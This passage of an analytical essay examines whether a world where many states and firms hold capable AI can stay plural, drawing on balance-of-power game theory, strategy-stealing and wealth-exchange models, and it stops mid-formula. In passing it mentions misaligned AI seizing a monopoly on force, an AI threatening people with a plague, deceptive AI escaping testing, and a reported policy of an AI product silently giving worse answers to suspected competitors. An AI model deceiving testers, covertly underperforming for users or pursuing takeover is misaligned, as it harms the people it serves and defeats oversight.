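# The stability of a multipolar world in which capable AI is widely held

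## What a world with many holders of capable AI is

A multipolar AI world is one in which several states, firms or other groups run capable AI systems for their own ends and none can dominate the rest. Writers on AI borrowed the word "multipolar" from international relations, where scholars study how the number of great powers in a system affects war and peace. On the forum LessWrong, where much of this debate takes place, the reference entry *Multipolar Scenarios* defines the idea most simply, as a future where no single AI or agent takes over the world. AI developers already have to decide whether to publish their models, and the right choice depends partly on whether such a world could last.

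### Open weights and access through a service

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers. Training sets these numbers, called parameters or weights, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. If the developer publishes the file for anyone to download, the model has open weights. People who download it can run it on their own machines, change its behavior with further training and pass copies to others, and the developer cannot take it back.

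When a company offers a model as a service, it keeps the weights on its own servers, and the customer sends in a question or a task and receives the output. The company can log the traffic, change the model or close the account. Andy Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (July 2026) describes a policy at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, under which its product could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be using it to train competing systems. Anthropic reversed course after researchers objected, but it bothered Konwinski that the company had assumed the decision was its own to make. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, in *The AI Balance of Power* (2026), warns that AI firms could also cut weaker states off from models or computing power in a dispute over taxes or content rules. A company cannot withdraw or quietly alter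 a model whose weights a user already has on a disk, but it can still refuse to rent that user the computing power to run it.

Open weights do not give everyone equal power, though. The best open models trail the best closed ones by some months, and anyone who downloads a model still needs chips and electricity to run it. Someone with a thousand times the hardware can run roughly a thousand times as many copies. GPUs are the processors that train and run AI models. By Segal's figures, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025, and China had 15 percent.

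### Holders and poles

A holder is any state, firm or group that can run capable AI for its own purposes. A pole is a holder strong enough that no rival can safely ignore it. A hospital that runs an open model on its own server is a holder but will never be a pole, so releasing models openly could create millions of holders without adding any poles.

A system with several poles is multipolar. A system with exactly two is bipolar, which writers on AI usually treat as a kind of multipolarity. A system is unipolar when it has one pole that all the other actors together cannot check, so a front-runner that a coalition could still stop does not make the world unipolar.

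Segal calls the AI world "currently bipolar". In 2024 the United States produced forty notable models, China fifteen and Europe three. The European Union, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states hope to make the system multipolar by becoming strong in some part of the supply chain, though Segal suspects this may be unrealistic. The number of poles also depends on whether companies count separately from states. American private investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024, while the US government put roughly $3.3 billion into nondefense AI research in fiscal 2025. A leading lab is a separate pole if it can defy its government, but part of the state's strength if the government can commandeer it. Segal thinks this question is unsettled, and points to the Pentagon's decision to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk while American forces were using its model in operations in Iran.

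"Unipolar" also has a looser sense. The political scientist Nuno Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured*, applies it to the world after the Cold War because no other state came near the United States in military spending and reach. But Russia and China kept their nuclear weapons, and the United States could not have disarmed them without unacceptable losses. In *Pause at least after unipolarity*, David Matolcsi (2026) expects AI to produce a stronger and more stable unipolarity than the United States had in 2000, close to a worldwide monopoly on violence. This is the strict sense, which is the one that matters for whether plurality survives.

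A model can be powerful without making any one of its holders powerful. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, part of a reading guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, points out that all the copies of an AI program could together outperform the rest of humanity and still give nobody control of the world, because different people might control different copies. Open weights produce this situation, at least as long as the copies serve their owners.

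### Takeoff, decisive strategic advantage and the singleton

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. *Plan B for Strong AI* (Bess, 2020) makes the usual distinction between a hard takeoff, which is swift, radical and driven by machines that improve themselves, and a soft one, which is slow and incremental. *The Polarity Problem*, by Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein, uses a narrower definition, in which takeoff ends as soon as an AI acts on its own and can plan and carry out an attack or a defense. That could happen well before the AI is superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any human.

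The speed of takeoff matters because rival projects are rarely equally advanced. Grace reports that in past technological races the leading project was typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next. If the lead is one year and takeoff lasts twenty years, the follower stays a little behind and can anticipate what comes next. With the same lead and a three-month takeoff, the leader finishes before the follower starts.

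Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a position strong enough to allow complete world domination. According to the EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, the requirements depend on the era, since technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might achieve little now, and domination may require much more than the ability to destroy. A nuclear power that could ruin its enemies but would be ruined in return does not have this advantage.

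A winner might then set up a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. The concept is much broader than dictatorship. A democratic world republic would qualify, as would a superintelligent machine that hardly anyone noticed, or even a moral code that everyone came to follow because its followers favored one another and punished outsiders. A singleton could contain many different people and groups pursuing their own goals, much as a liberal state does.

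So someone could have a decisive strategic advantage without creating a singleton, if they chose not to use the advantage. A singleton could also form by consent, without anyone ever having had such an advantage.

### Two views of plurality

Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds decentralized AI projects, makes the case for many holders in *Multipolar AI is Underrated*. She treats unipolar and multipolar worlds as ends of a spectrum. At one end, a single authority controls one superintelligent system and polices everybody else. At the other, AI agents, people and hybrids of the two cooperate through shared protocols and institutions. She claims only that people have explored the multipolar end too little, not that it is more likely or even better. Her main worry about the unipolar end is that nobody could correct its mistakes. A sole holder might permanently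 lock in its own values, and the top position would attract ruthless people. One organization would also test its systems less thoroughly than a field of rivals would, so a deceptive AI would be more likely to go undetected. She adds that the mere prospect of a sole winner could provoke others to strike first.

Her technical model is secure software in which each component gets only the authority it needs, so that breaking into one does not give an attacker access to the rest. She also expects personal AI agents to make it easy for large numbers of people to find, negotiate and enforce bargains, which would reduce the need for a central broker.

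Konwinski argues from democracy and open science, both of which he sees as built on distrust of concentrated power. He fears a "permissioned frontier", where researchers can reach the best systems only by joining one of a few secretive companies. His precedent is the internet, which stayed open because particular people chose protocols that anyone could build on, even when incumbents had every reason to close it. He wants a well-funded research commons, not openness at all costs, and concedes that the commons would not match the budgets of the largest labs.

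These are good reasons to want plurality, but they do little to show that it would survive serious competition among the holders. Duettmann herself lists constant takeover attempts among the dangers of a multipolar world. In a guest passage in Grace's guide, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues more directly that no small group will come to dominate the world. New technologies usually spread, he writes, and a small group with a technical edge still does research more slowly than everyone else combined unless the edge is enormous. A team with a billion dollars would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he considers conceivable but unlikely. He still expects that in a war, coalitions would share technology among themselves until at most a handful of factions remained, far fewer than Duettmann has in mind.

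Others see a world with many powers as a phase. Matolcsi describes the alternative to an eventual single power as hostile great powers pointing missiles at each other forever, building ever better AI and carrying their rivalry into space, without any of them ever gaining a large enough lead and exploiting it. He grants that this is possible but finds it hard to believe. He expects the monopoly on force to go to a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with those of humans), a victorious country or, as he hopes, a coalition formed by agreement.

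*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a LessWrong essay, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It argues that while AI is shifting the balance between nations, several groups might gain a decisive strategic advantage at different times, and that it is implausible that all of them would refrain from using it. Deterrence could keep the situation stable for a while, with each state threatening to sabotage any rival AI project that was about to pull ahead, but the essay expects this to last only until a treaty replaces it. The essay gives about a 17 percent chance to a unipolar outcome, 25 percent to a multipolar one and 58 percent to existential catastrophe. These figures are one writer's guesses, calculated by multiplying coarse fractions, so their exact values are not reliable.

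Bostrom's *Superintelligence* also allows that a multipolar period could end later, if a second technological leap gives one party a decisive advantage or the parties unify by treaty. In the 2005 essay, he thought it more likely than not that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton, and that a singleton with good enough surveillance might be permanently stable.

Suppose a balance of power has a one percent chance of breaking in any given year and, once broken, never comes back. It then has about an even chance of surviving 69 years and almost no chance of surviving a thousand. Anyone who thinks plurality can last has to show either that the yearly risk falls toward zero or that a single winner can lose its dominance.

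This style of argument has a weak track record. Commenters on Matolcsi's post pointed out that around 1950 Bertrand Russell predicted world government, global war or a collapse of population by 2000, and none of these happened. One reply was that military technology slowed down unexpectedly, so nobody built a reliable defense against nuclear missiles, and that AI will speed it up again. Another commenter doubted this because bombs grew vastly more powerful over the same years, and instead credited the balance between attack and defense, along with the treaty that limited missile defenses. If the second explanation is right, rivals can maintain a balance through rapid technical change, and the case for an inevitable winner is weaker than it seems.

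Some of the disagreement is about definitions. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* classifies a treaty that AI systems enforce on every nation as "multipolar", while Matolcsi calls much the same arrangement unipolar, and it would fit Bostrom's definition of a singleton. The line can be blurry, as in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), which recommends a path on which American and Chinese government action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Matolcsi reads it as a story in which countries keep their missiles trained on one another until late, and which then glosses over how that threat goes away. It is useful to call such a world multipolar only if its members could still resist the enforcer, at least by all acting together.

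### Whether plurality is likely, lasting or good

Much of this writing mixes three questions: whether many poles will arise, whether they will last, and whether they would be good for people. On the first, a Chatham House paper argues that many poles may arise, as defense spending and local suppliers make it harder for one or two actors to dominate the AI industry. The literature on unipolarity already separates the last two questions; Monteiro notes that it treats a unipolar system's durability and its peacefulness as distinct issues. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein judge multipolar outcomes safer for humanity and separately model how probable those outcomes are. They tell readers who disagree about safety to keep the model but reverse the recommendations.

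This report addresses the second question, whether power stays spread among many holders over time and whether open release of models helps keep it that way. This is separate from whether such a world would be good to live in, since even a miserable one could last for centuries.

A world with many holders of capable AI could collapse into one dominated by a single holder or bloc in three main ways. If attack is much easier than defense, a holder that strikes first and effectively can eliminate the others. If advantages compound, a leader that reinvests its gains grows faster than its rivals until they are too weak to matter. Holders could also keep joining the strongest bloc until no significant holder is left outside it.

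Three forces work against any one holder becoming dominant. Copying, whether through open release, imitation or theft, gives followers what the leader paid to discover. Balancing brings weaker holders together against any holder that is getting too strong. Deterrence discourages attacks because even the winner would lose more than it could gain.

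## What it means for such a world to be stable

People who call a multipolar world stable may mean that its poles will survive, that it will stay peaceful, or only that nobody in it has a reason to change course. A world can be stable in one of these senses but not another. Scholars have long argued over how many great powers are safest, partly because they used "stability" to mean different things.

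### Five meanings

In the most basic sense, called system stability, a system is stable if every pole survives, even if some grow and others shrink. A system can be stable in this sense while wars kill many people and weaker states disappear. *Grand Strategy* (Christopher McCallion, 2024), an explainer for the think tank Defense Priorities, lists the powers that tried to dominate Europe and lost to coalitions: the Habsburgs, France under the Bourbons and Napoleon, and Germany twice. France lost in 1815 but remained a great power. Poland, a weaker state, vanished from the map in 1795 and returned only after the First World War, although Europe was multipolar the whole time.

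A stricter form of stability, resource stability, requires that no actor's share of power changes. Van Belle (1998), in *Balance of Power and System Stability*, calls such a system frozen. He points out that resource stability guarantees system stability, since an actor whose share never changes can never fall to zero. The reverse doesn't hold, because shares can rise and fall for centuries without any actor disappearing. Fixed shares don't guarantee peace either, since two equal states could fight for decades and lose equally.

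Stability can also mean recovery from a small disturbance, as when a marble at the bottom of a bowl rolls back after a nudge. A distribution of power is dynamically stable if the gaps between holders shrink again after such a disturbance. Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer, in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (1964), contrast their own definition with a version of this one from Lewis Fry Richardson, a mathematician who studied arms races.

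A simple arms race model in Richardson's style shows how little dynamic stability can guarantee. Let x and y be the arms of two rivals. Each side adds arms at a rate of k for every unit the other has and cuts them at a rate of a for every unit of its own, because arms are expensive. Then x changes at the rate ky − ax, and y at the rate kx − ay. The gap x − y changes at the rate −(k + a)(x − y), so it always shrinks. But the total x + y changes at the rate (k − a)(x + y), so if k is larger than a, both arsenals grow without limit even as they converge. Similarly, AI capabilities could keep growing rapidly without any rival pulling ahead.

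Many people call a world stable if no major war occurs. A world under one hegemon could meet this standard and still fail every test of plurality. McCallion describes hegemonic stability theory, which holds that the best available arrangement is a benevolent hegemon that suppresses rivalry among the other states. He thinks the theory is weak, partly because the hegemon wears itself out paying for everyone's security. The Cold War also met this standard, at least between the superpowers, yet one of its two poles disappeared. The Soviet Union had closed much of the gap in nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but two decades later it no longer existed.

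Game theorists use a different definition of stability. They call a situation an equilibrium if no actor would gain by changing its behavior while the others kept to theirs. An equilibrium can be bad for the actors in it. Weak states under a hegemon may hate the arrangement and still have no reason to revolt alone. Two armies may both want to stop fighting, but whichever stops first loses. This definition does not account for moves that several actors make together, which matter most when three or more powers are involved.

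### Survival and shares with three actors

The most careful treatment of survival and shares is *The Balance of Power* (1989), by Emerson Niou, Peter Ordeshook and Gregory Rose. They use game theory to ask when states can survive with no authority above them. Each state has some quantity of resources, which are both its goal and its means of fighting. The only explicit rule, given in *Basic elements of a model and definitions of stability*, is that any player can overcome a weaker one. States can also give resources to each other.

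Suppose A has 120 units, B has 100 and C has 80. A coalition wins if it has more than half the total, or more than 150 units, and loses otherwise. An actor is essential if it can turn some losing coalition into a winning one by joining it. All three are essential here, because none can win alone and any two can beat the third.

Now suppose A and B, with 220 units between them, threaten to carve up C, which has 80. A and B also have to worry about each other, because either could destroy the other if it came out of the war with more than 150. B therefore won't agree to A taking more than 30 of C's units. C can offer A those 30 units, which brings A to 150 without fighting and leaves C with 50 instead of nothing. R. Harrison Wagner's *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power* (1986) had already described this escape, in which the victim brings one rival up to exactly half of the total.

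The shares are now 150, 100 and 50, and nobody can profitably move:

- If A attacks C, B has to help C. A would otherwise pass the halfway mark and come for B next. B and C together have 150, which is enough to hold A off.
- If B attacks C, A can join C's side with 200 against 100, and B is finished.
- If B and C attack A, it is 150 against 150, and they can't win.

An actor with exactly half of all resources can't gain by force, because everyone else must unite against it, and the others can't take anything from it either. This distribution is resource stable, and therefore also system stable. Niou and colleagues conclude that both sorts of stability are possible among purely selfish states.

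If A, B and C each have 100 units of power, none can gain by attacking alone, but any two can threaten the third, which can then protect itself by giving 50 units to one of them. The shares become 150, 100 and 50. All three survive, so the equal split is system stable, but the shares don't stay equal. Giving everyone the same AI model would therefore not keep their power equal, even if it made them equal at first.

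Small actors are worse off still. Suppose a fourth actor, D, joins, and the shares are 100, 95, 95 and 10. Any two of the large actors can still win without D, and none of them can win with only D's help. Nobody needs D as an ally, so in the model the others can divide up its share. Most people who download an open model are in D's position. Capable AI protects its holder only if the holder's support could change who wins, or if an attacker would lose more than it gained.

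The frozen distribution is also fragile. If A grows slightly faster than the others and its share passes one half, B and C can no longer stop it even together. Resource stability, as Niou and colleagues define it, rules out changes by force or threat but allows changes that come from differences in economic growth, the subject of a RAND model discussed later. So 150, 100 and 50 is resource stable but dynamically unstable. In *Resource stability and the balance of power*, they also warn that shifts in shares may themselves upset the system and lead to conflict.

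In a follow-up paper, *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, Niou and Ordeshook (1990) compare their model to the frictionless planes of introductory physics and claim only that a balance secures every state's sovereignty in "at least one world, albeit abstract". The result depends mainly on three assumptions: everyone knows everyone's strength, the slightest edge guarantees victory, and a victim can transfer power to a rival, losing what the rival gains. Chips and territory can change hands roughly this way, but AI model weights can't, because a holder that gives away a copy still has its own. By sharing weights, C could bring A up to A's limit without becoming any weaker in absolute terms, but it would have little to offer if A already had an AI model just as good.

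The survival result seems to depend on more than goodwill between actors. Wagner, using a different model, found that systems of two to five actors can be stable even when one actor's gain is always another's loss, and that conflict promotes stability. In the example above, C survives because A and B don't trust each other.

### How many poles are safest

In an older dispute over whether more poles make the world safer, Deutsch and Singer argued that they do. They defined stability broadly, as the probability that the system keeps its essential characteristics, no nation becomes dominant, most members survive and large-scale war does not occur. For a single nation, it meant the probability of staying independent without having to fight for survival. Their definition combines survival, plurality and peace in one probability, though their main argument was about war.

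Deutsch and Singer began by counting relationships. Among n actors there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so two actors form one pair, five form ten and ten form forty-five. Each actor has limited attention, and if it divides that attention evenly, each of the others gets 1/(n − 1) of it. They suppose that a nation must devote some minimum share of its attention to another before it will move toward armed conflict. If that minimum were one fifth and attention were divided evenly, no actor in a system of seven or more would have enough for a fight with anyone. Having more independent actors also makes it more likely that alliances cut across one another, so that opponents on one issue are partners on another.

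The argument's weak point is its assumption that governments divide their attention evenly among other states. They concentrate on the states they fear most, which depends largely on geography. McCallion notes that NATO's eastern members fear Russia more than its western members do. Adding a distant country to the system does little to distract Poland from Russia. Capable AI would weaken the argument further, because a state that can run thousands of copies of an analyst can watch every rival closely at once. The limit would then be computing power, which is much easier to expand than a foreign minister's attention.

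Kenneth Waltz, the founder of neorealism in political science, argued in 1964 that a world with two poles is safest. With only one serious rival, each superpower knows whom to watch and is less likely to misjudge a crisis. More poles mean more relationships to misread. Waltz disagreed with Deutsch and Singer over whether this growth in the number of pairs dilutes hostility or multiplies mistakes. According to Michael Haas's 1970 summary of the controversy, Waltz's evidence was the relative peace since the Second World War. Waltz used "stability" mainly to mean the absence of major war.

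Waltz later separated peace from durability. In *The Emerging Structure of International Politics* (1993), he described the multipolar world as prone to war but very stable, because almost nothing short of the Second World War could leave it with fewer than several poles. He considered the bipolar world more peaceful but less durable. He therefore ended up fairly close to Deutsch and Singer on whether many poles last longer than two. Deutsch and Singer thought tight bipolar systems were much less stable in both the short and the long run, though in their model even multipolar systems eventually destroy themselves. They hoped that a move to more poles would give people time to find a more dependable system.

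The evidence that a bipolar world is peaceful comes from essentially one case, the Cold War, and nuclear weapons could also explain that peace. Waltz credited these weapons with keeping the great powers from fighting directly. He also thought they would make a multipolar world safer than it used to be, since any state that can retaliate after a first strike is too dangerous to attack, however many such states there are. If that is right, the number of poles matters less than whether each can deter an attack. Waltz's forecasts are another reason for caution about theories based on the number of poles. He expected China, Japan and Germany to be pulled toward great-power status, but only China became a great power. He also doubted that NATO would survive, and it has since grown.

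The present argument over open AI models closely resembles an earlier one over the spread of nuclear weapons. According to *Nuclear Technology, Multipolarity, and International Stability* (1966), traditional theory held that a system with many powers was more stable than one with two, while arms-control theorists generally saw each new nuclear power as a threat to stability. Both could be right, because more nuclear states can make it harder for anyone to dominate and also make it more likely that someone uses a bomb. Releasing a powerful AI model might likewise help keep power spread among many actors and still increase the number of attacks.

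### Concentration inside states, and cartels

A multipolar world can still have highly concentrated power within each state. Europe in Louis XIV's time had several great powers, but his subjects had very little say in how France was run. Twelve governments could each have AI systems good enough to do the work of soldiers, police and tax collectors, so that none of them depended on its population anymore. The world would be multipolar, but someone living in one of those countries would experience it as a world with a single power, except perhaps for the chance to emigrate.

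Releasing a model's weights affects the distribution of power among countries differently from the distribution within them. A published model may help a second-tier state keep up with the leaders even if that state forbids its citizens to run it. Or citizens may be free to run it but have too little computing power to threaten the government. Evidence that release spreads capability among countries is therefore weak evidence that it spreads power within them.

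A small group of poles could also protect its position by agreement, much as sellers in a cartel limit competition among themselves and keep newcomers out. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognizes as nuclear-weapon states only the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967, and commits its other members not to acquire nuclear weapons. There are now nine nuclear powers, but none of the original five has lost its arsenal. The leading AI powers could try the same by restricting the sale of advanced chips and banning the publication of strong models. If this worked, the arrangement would be system stable and might come close to resource stable, but it would exclude almost everyone.

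A cartel is an awkward case for supporters of open release because it might preserve plurality among a few poles for longer than open competition would, by stopping models from spreading. But it lasts only if its members keep wanting the deal, and each might do better by cheating in secret. A member that expects the others to cheat has little reason to comply.

### The meaning used from here on

From here on, "stable" without qualification refers to system stability over decades, meaning that the poles survive as poles even if their shares change or they fight. Minor holders may come and go. Losing one pole is a failure by this standard, but it need not make the world unipolar. When Austria-Hungary broke up in 1918, for example, several great powers remained. The failure matters more if poles continue to be lost until the remaining ones together can't check the strongest.

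Decades are a reasonable horizon for judging stability, because permanence is too strict a standard and a year or two is too lenient. With the one percent yearly risk of collapse from the earlier example, a plural world has about a three in four chance of lasting thirty years, which is worth having even if it falls well short of permanence.

Nobody can wait thirty years to find out whether such a world is stable, so the practical test is whether a lab that pulls ahead through a discovery has a larger or smaller lead a year later. The lead should be measured in shares of power, because absolute gaps can mislead. If holders with 120 and 100 units of power both grow by ten percent, the gap widens from 20 to 22 units, but their shares stay the same. A ten-point lead in shares that shrinks by a fifth every year falls to about one point after ten years, while one that grows by a fifth every year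 reaches about 62.

Shrinking gaps in power are good evidence of stability, but they are not enough when a single shock can be large. Suppose the leader has 40 percent of all power and could defeat everyone else if it had more than half. If a breakthrough raises its share by five points, the others still have time to copy it and catch up. A breakthrough that adds fifteen points immediately gives the leader 55 percent, and if it attacks right away, the others will be defeated however quickly they could have closed the gap.

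## Why equal access might preserve each holder's share

If every holder has the same tools, one that finds a good way to gain power will soon face rivals using the same method, so nobody's share should change much. This is the strongest general reason to expect power to stay widely held, because it doesn't depend on which methods turn out to work. AI researchers call this argument strategy-stealing, a term from the mathematics of board games.

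### Strategy-stealing in games

In the 1940s the mathematician John Nash used strategy-stealing to show that the first player can always win at Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones and a draw is impossible. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could place a stone anywhere, ignore it, and then follow that strategy as if moving second. An extra stone never hurts in Hex, so the first player would win too. They can't both win, so the second player has no such strategy, and because Hex has no draws, the first player must have one. Nash's proof doesn't show what the winning moves are.

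The proof works only if both players have the same moves available and an extra move never does harm. It fails in chess, where a player would sometimes rather pass than move. The point is that an equally good strategy is available, not that a player should copy an opponent move by move. In Go, a player who mirrors every move can lose to an opponent who fights for the center of the board. Equal options still don't guarantee equal results, since in Hex whoever moves first can win.

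### Christiano's argument

Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, applied the idea to a contest between humans and misaligned AI. Suppose the AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources and humans control the other 99 percent. If the humans split into 99 equal groups, and each gains influence as effectively as the AI does, then by symmetry all 100 parties should end up with equal shares, leaving humans with 99 percent. The assumption is that for any strategy the AI could use, a group of humans with similar resources has an analogous one that captures about as much "flexible influence", which is influence, such as money, that its owner can decide how to use later.

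Christiano concluded that the assumption isn't really true but is close enough to serve as a starting point, and he listed eleven ways it could fail. Applying the argument to rivalry among states and firms extends it beyond the question he was asking, though in some respects it fits them better. The failure he considered most important is that people may learn to build smart AI without learning to make it pursue their goals. Among human rivals, that disadvantage falls on everyone who uses AI. Human rivals also all need food and breathable air, whereas an AI that needs neither could threaten people with a plague without being at risk itself.

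### The theorem behind it

The symmetry argument comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. Each of n players chooses an action without knowing some fact about the world. The actions and that fact determine each player's share, and the shares add up to one. The game is symmetric, so who a player is doesn't affect their share. Taylor proved that, for any whole number k above one, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can get at least (k − 1)/k of the expected shares if it knows the others' policy.

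For a coalition of 99 players out of 100, k is 100. Suppose the outsider chooses action A with 70 percent probability and B with 30 percent. Each coalition member independently chooses with the same probabilities, which doesn't require knowing which action is better. All 100 players then have identical prospects, so each has an expected share of 1/100 and the coalition's is 99/100.

The guarantee is weaker for smaller majorities. A commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that a majority's share can shrink even in a symmetric game. For example, suppose five players each pick red or blue, everyone in the larger group pays a dollar, and the smaller group splits the money. Two allies who pick different colors will together always gain money from the other three. If each player starts with a dollar, the three begin with 60 percent of the money and can't finish with more than 50 percent.

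The symmetry argument protects a large majority against an upstart, but it doesn't protect one small holder against all the others. Taylor also showed that in some symmetric games a united majority takes nearly everything. Suppose 100 players each pick a number from one to a thousand, and those who picked the most popular number split the prize. If 51 of them secretly agree on a random number, each of the other 49 has one chance in a thousand of matching it, and together they expect less than a thousandth of the prize. Companies that agree on a secret technical standard can similarly shut out a rival, however good its engineers are.

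### Equal chances and unequal outcomes

Taylor's result concerns expected shares, which can stay equal even if a single holder ends up with all the power. If 100 holders enter a fair lottery for control of the world, each has an expected share of 1 percent before the draw, but one of them controls everything afterwards.

A long series of small, fair bets can have the same result. *A new probabilistic analysis of the yard-sale model* (Börgers and Greengard, 2023) studies identical agents who meet in random pairs and bet a fraction of the poorer agent's wealth on a fair coin flip. Each agent's expected wealth never changes. Yet in the long run one agent almost surely owns everything, and each agent's chance of being that one equals its initial share of the wealth.

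Suppose two agents with 50 units each repeatedly bet a fifth of the poorer one's wealth. The loser of the first bet drops to 40. The next bet is for a fifth of 40, or 8, so even a win brings that agent back only to 48. Each bet raises the sum of the squared wealth shares, a standard measure of concentration, by 2w² on average, where w is the stake as a share of total wealth. That sum can't exceed one, so the stakes must eventually shrink toward zero. Since each stake is a fifth of the poorer agent's wealth, this happens only as the other agent comes to own nearly everything.

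How quickly luck erodes a poorer agent's wealth depends on the stakes. If an agent much poorer than its rivals bets 10 percent of its wealth each time, one win and one loss leave it with 99 percent of what it started with. At one bet a year, its wealth would typically take about 140 years to halve. If it bet 50 percent each time, that would take about five years. Over a few decades, then, luck alone is a minor threat to plurality if rivals risk only small parts of what they own, but a serious one if they regularly risk half.

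A mechanism that favors weaker agents can prevent the collapse. Börgers and Greengard note that even a tiny wealth tax, shared out equally, keeps every agent above a fixed floor. But the floor may be very low. With 100 agents and a tax of 1 percent per round, it is 0.01 percent of all wealth, which is too little to make anyone a pole. According to the review *Twenty-five years of random asset exchange modeling* (2023), giving the poorer side better odds in each bet can also prevent the collapse. Among AI holders, copying could have a similar effect to the tax if it helps laggards more than leaders.

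### What the argument requires

Strategy-stealing preserves shares among rival holders of AI only if they have the same options and can observe or rediscover one another's strategies. Returns must also be proportional to resources, and a holder's goals must not affect how well it competes.

Holders rarely have the same options. Taylor acknowledges that the best way to gain resources depends on facts such as one's location, so copying a rival means finding the equivalent move from a different position. She leaves open how to do that, and sometimes no equivalent exists. For example, the Netherlands can threaten to withhold the machines that print the most advanced chips because the Dutch company ASML is their only maker, but no AI model would let Brazil make the same threat.

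A strategy may also be secret, or too subtle to copy. When Wei Dai raised this problem in a comment on Christiano's post, Christiano answered that he meant a holder could use whatever procedure its rival used to find the strategy, not literally copy it. Dai later compared the problem to playing chess against a superhuman machine. The human can see that the machine is getting into better positions but can't stop it without letting another machine choose every move. Open weights make Christiano's answer more convincing, because rivals can put the same questions to the same model. But a holder with more chips can search for longer, and one with better spies can give the model better information.

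If returns are not proportional to resources, the weaker side can know exactly what the leader is doing and still be unable to copy it. For example, a holder with a hundredth of the leader's chips can't train an equally large model in the same time. Dividing the 99 percent into 99 groups is harmless only if 1 percent is enough to do everything that matters, and it wouldn't be enough if there were increasing returns to size. Copying also comes too late if a first strike destroys everyone who might have copied it.

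### Rivals with different goals

Most of the other failures on Christiano's list that apply to human rivals arise because some goals make their holders more competitive. The simplest case is saving. He imagines an AI that spends all its resources on influencing the future, while humans spend only a tenth of theirs that way. The AI's share then grows from 1 percent to perhaps 10 percent. Similarly, a state that invests its income in chips and power plants will gain on one that spends it on pensions, even if both run the same model.

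Christiano considers this a one-time advantage, which a majority might take back by taxing savers. But states can't usually tax one another, and in some economic models the advantage grows until it is total. Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, examine an economy whose households differ in patience and can't borrow. They prove that after a finite time the most patient household owns all the capital. It keeps saving at rates of return too low to satisfy the others, who gradually spend what they have. But Bouché and Pakhnin, in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, find that less patient agents can keep some capital if newcomers who own nothing keep entering the economy. Governments can also change their priorities, and one that saw a rival pulling ahead might cut pensions to build power plants.

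A reckless holder can use strategies that a cautious one would refuse. Suppose two companies run the same model, and one lets its AI agents deploy code without review while the other has engineers check everything. The first company moves faster until something goes badly wrong, and if nothing does, it takes the other's customers. The cautious company could also skip review, but it considers the risk too high.

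Scruples also keep some competitors from copying a rival's strategy. In his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith revisits the assumption and points out that some competitors will lie, cheat and steal while others won't. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons program after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons, while the United States had already given up its own. The program never gave the Soviet Union a decisive advantage, though, so refusing to copy a strategy doesn't always put a competitor at a disadvantage.

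Openness can be a weakness too. A government that censors its own internet can flood a democracy with AI-written propaganda, and the democracy can't easily reply in kind. It could protect its citizens by restricting their contact with outsiders, but Christiano doubts that people would accept the restrictions.

Unity is another advantage that rivals may be unable to copy. A dictator can commit all of a country's chips to one project, while thirty democracies with the same number of chips between them have to agree on who pays and who is in charge. Christiano expected AIs with simple, explicit goals to reach such agreements more easily than humans do, but he thought human methods of coordination were good enough that this wouldn't be a big problem.

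Threats, by contrast, can help the weak. In another of Christiano's examples, 1 percent of agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it, and the other 99 percent can't copy the tactic. North Korea's nuclear weapons give it far more bargaining power than its economy would. So strategy-stealing can fail without concentrating power, although threats protect small holders by making a catastrophe more likely.

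Carlsmith distinguishes all these problems from ordinary arms races, where every side would prefer smaller arsenals and an agreement can therefore benefit everyone. But a competitor that wants growth and power for their own sake has no reason to agree to slow down. Carlsmith thinks the strategy-stealing assumption "may well be false in important ways", and that the best futures would require a good deal of restraint on such competitors. He also finds this prospect frightening, because imposing that restraint takes great power. Anyone powerful enough to stop any holder from growing too fast might already be the single dominant power that plurality is supposed to prevent.

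### What open weights contribute

Publishing a model's weights gives every holder the same tool, but their options may still differ because publication doesn't equalize their chips, territory, secrets, patience or ruthlessness.

Even if all the other conditions held, strategy-stealing would only preserve the shares that holders started with. A state with a thousand times as many chips as its neighbor would stay a thousand times stronger. The United States is far ahead in computing. If power depended mainly on computing, and American companies acted together with their government, constant shares would preserve American dominance.

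Holders also don't have the same tool if someone keeps a better one private, as the developers of the best closed models now do. Such a developer can copy anything others do with an open model, but they can't copy everything it does with its own.

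## How the decisiveness of conflict settles whether rivals coexist

Strategy-stealing preserves shares only if returns are proportional to resources. If a holder with 60 percent of the resources wins much more than 60 percent of what the holders compete for, it starts the next contest further ahead. Economists study this relationship with contest success functions, formulas that turn each side's effort into its chance of winning or its share of the prize.

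### How far a small edge goes

The most common contest success function is the ratio form:

pᵢ = Fᵢᵐ / (F₁ᵐ + F₂ᵐ + … + Fₙᵐ)

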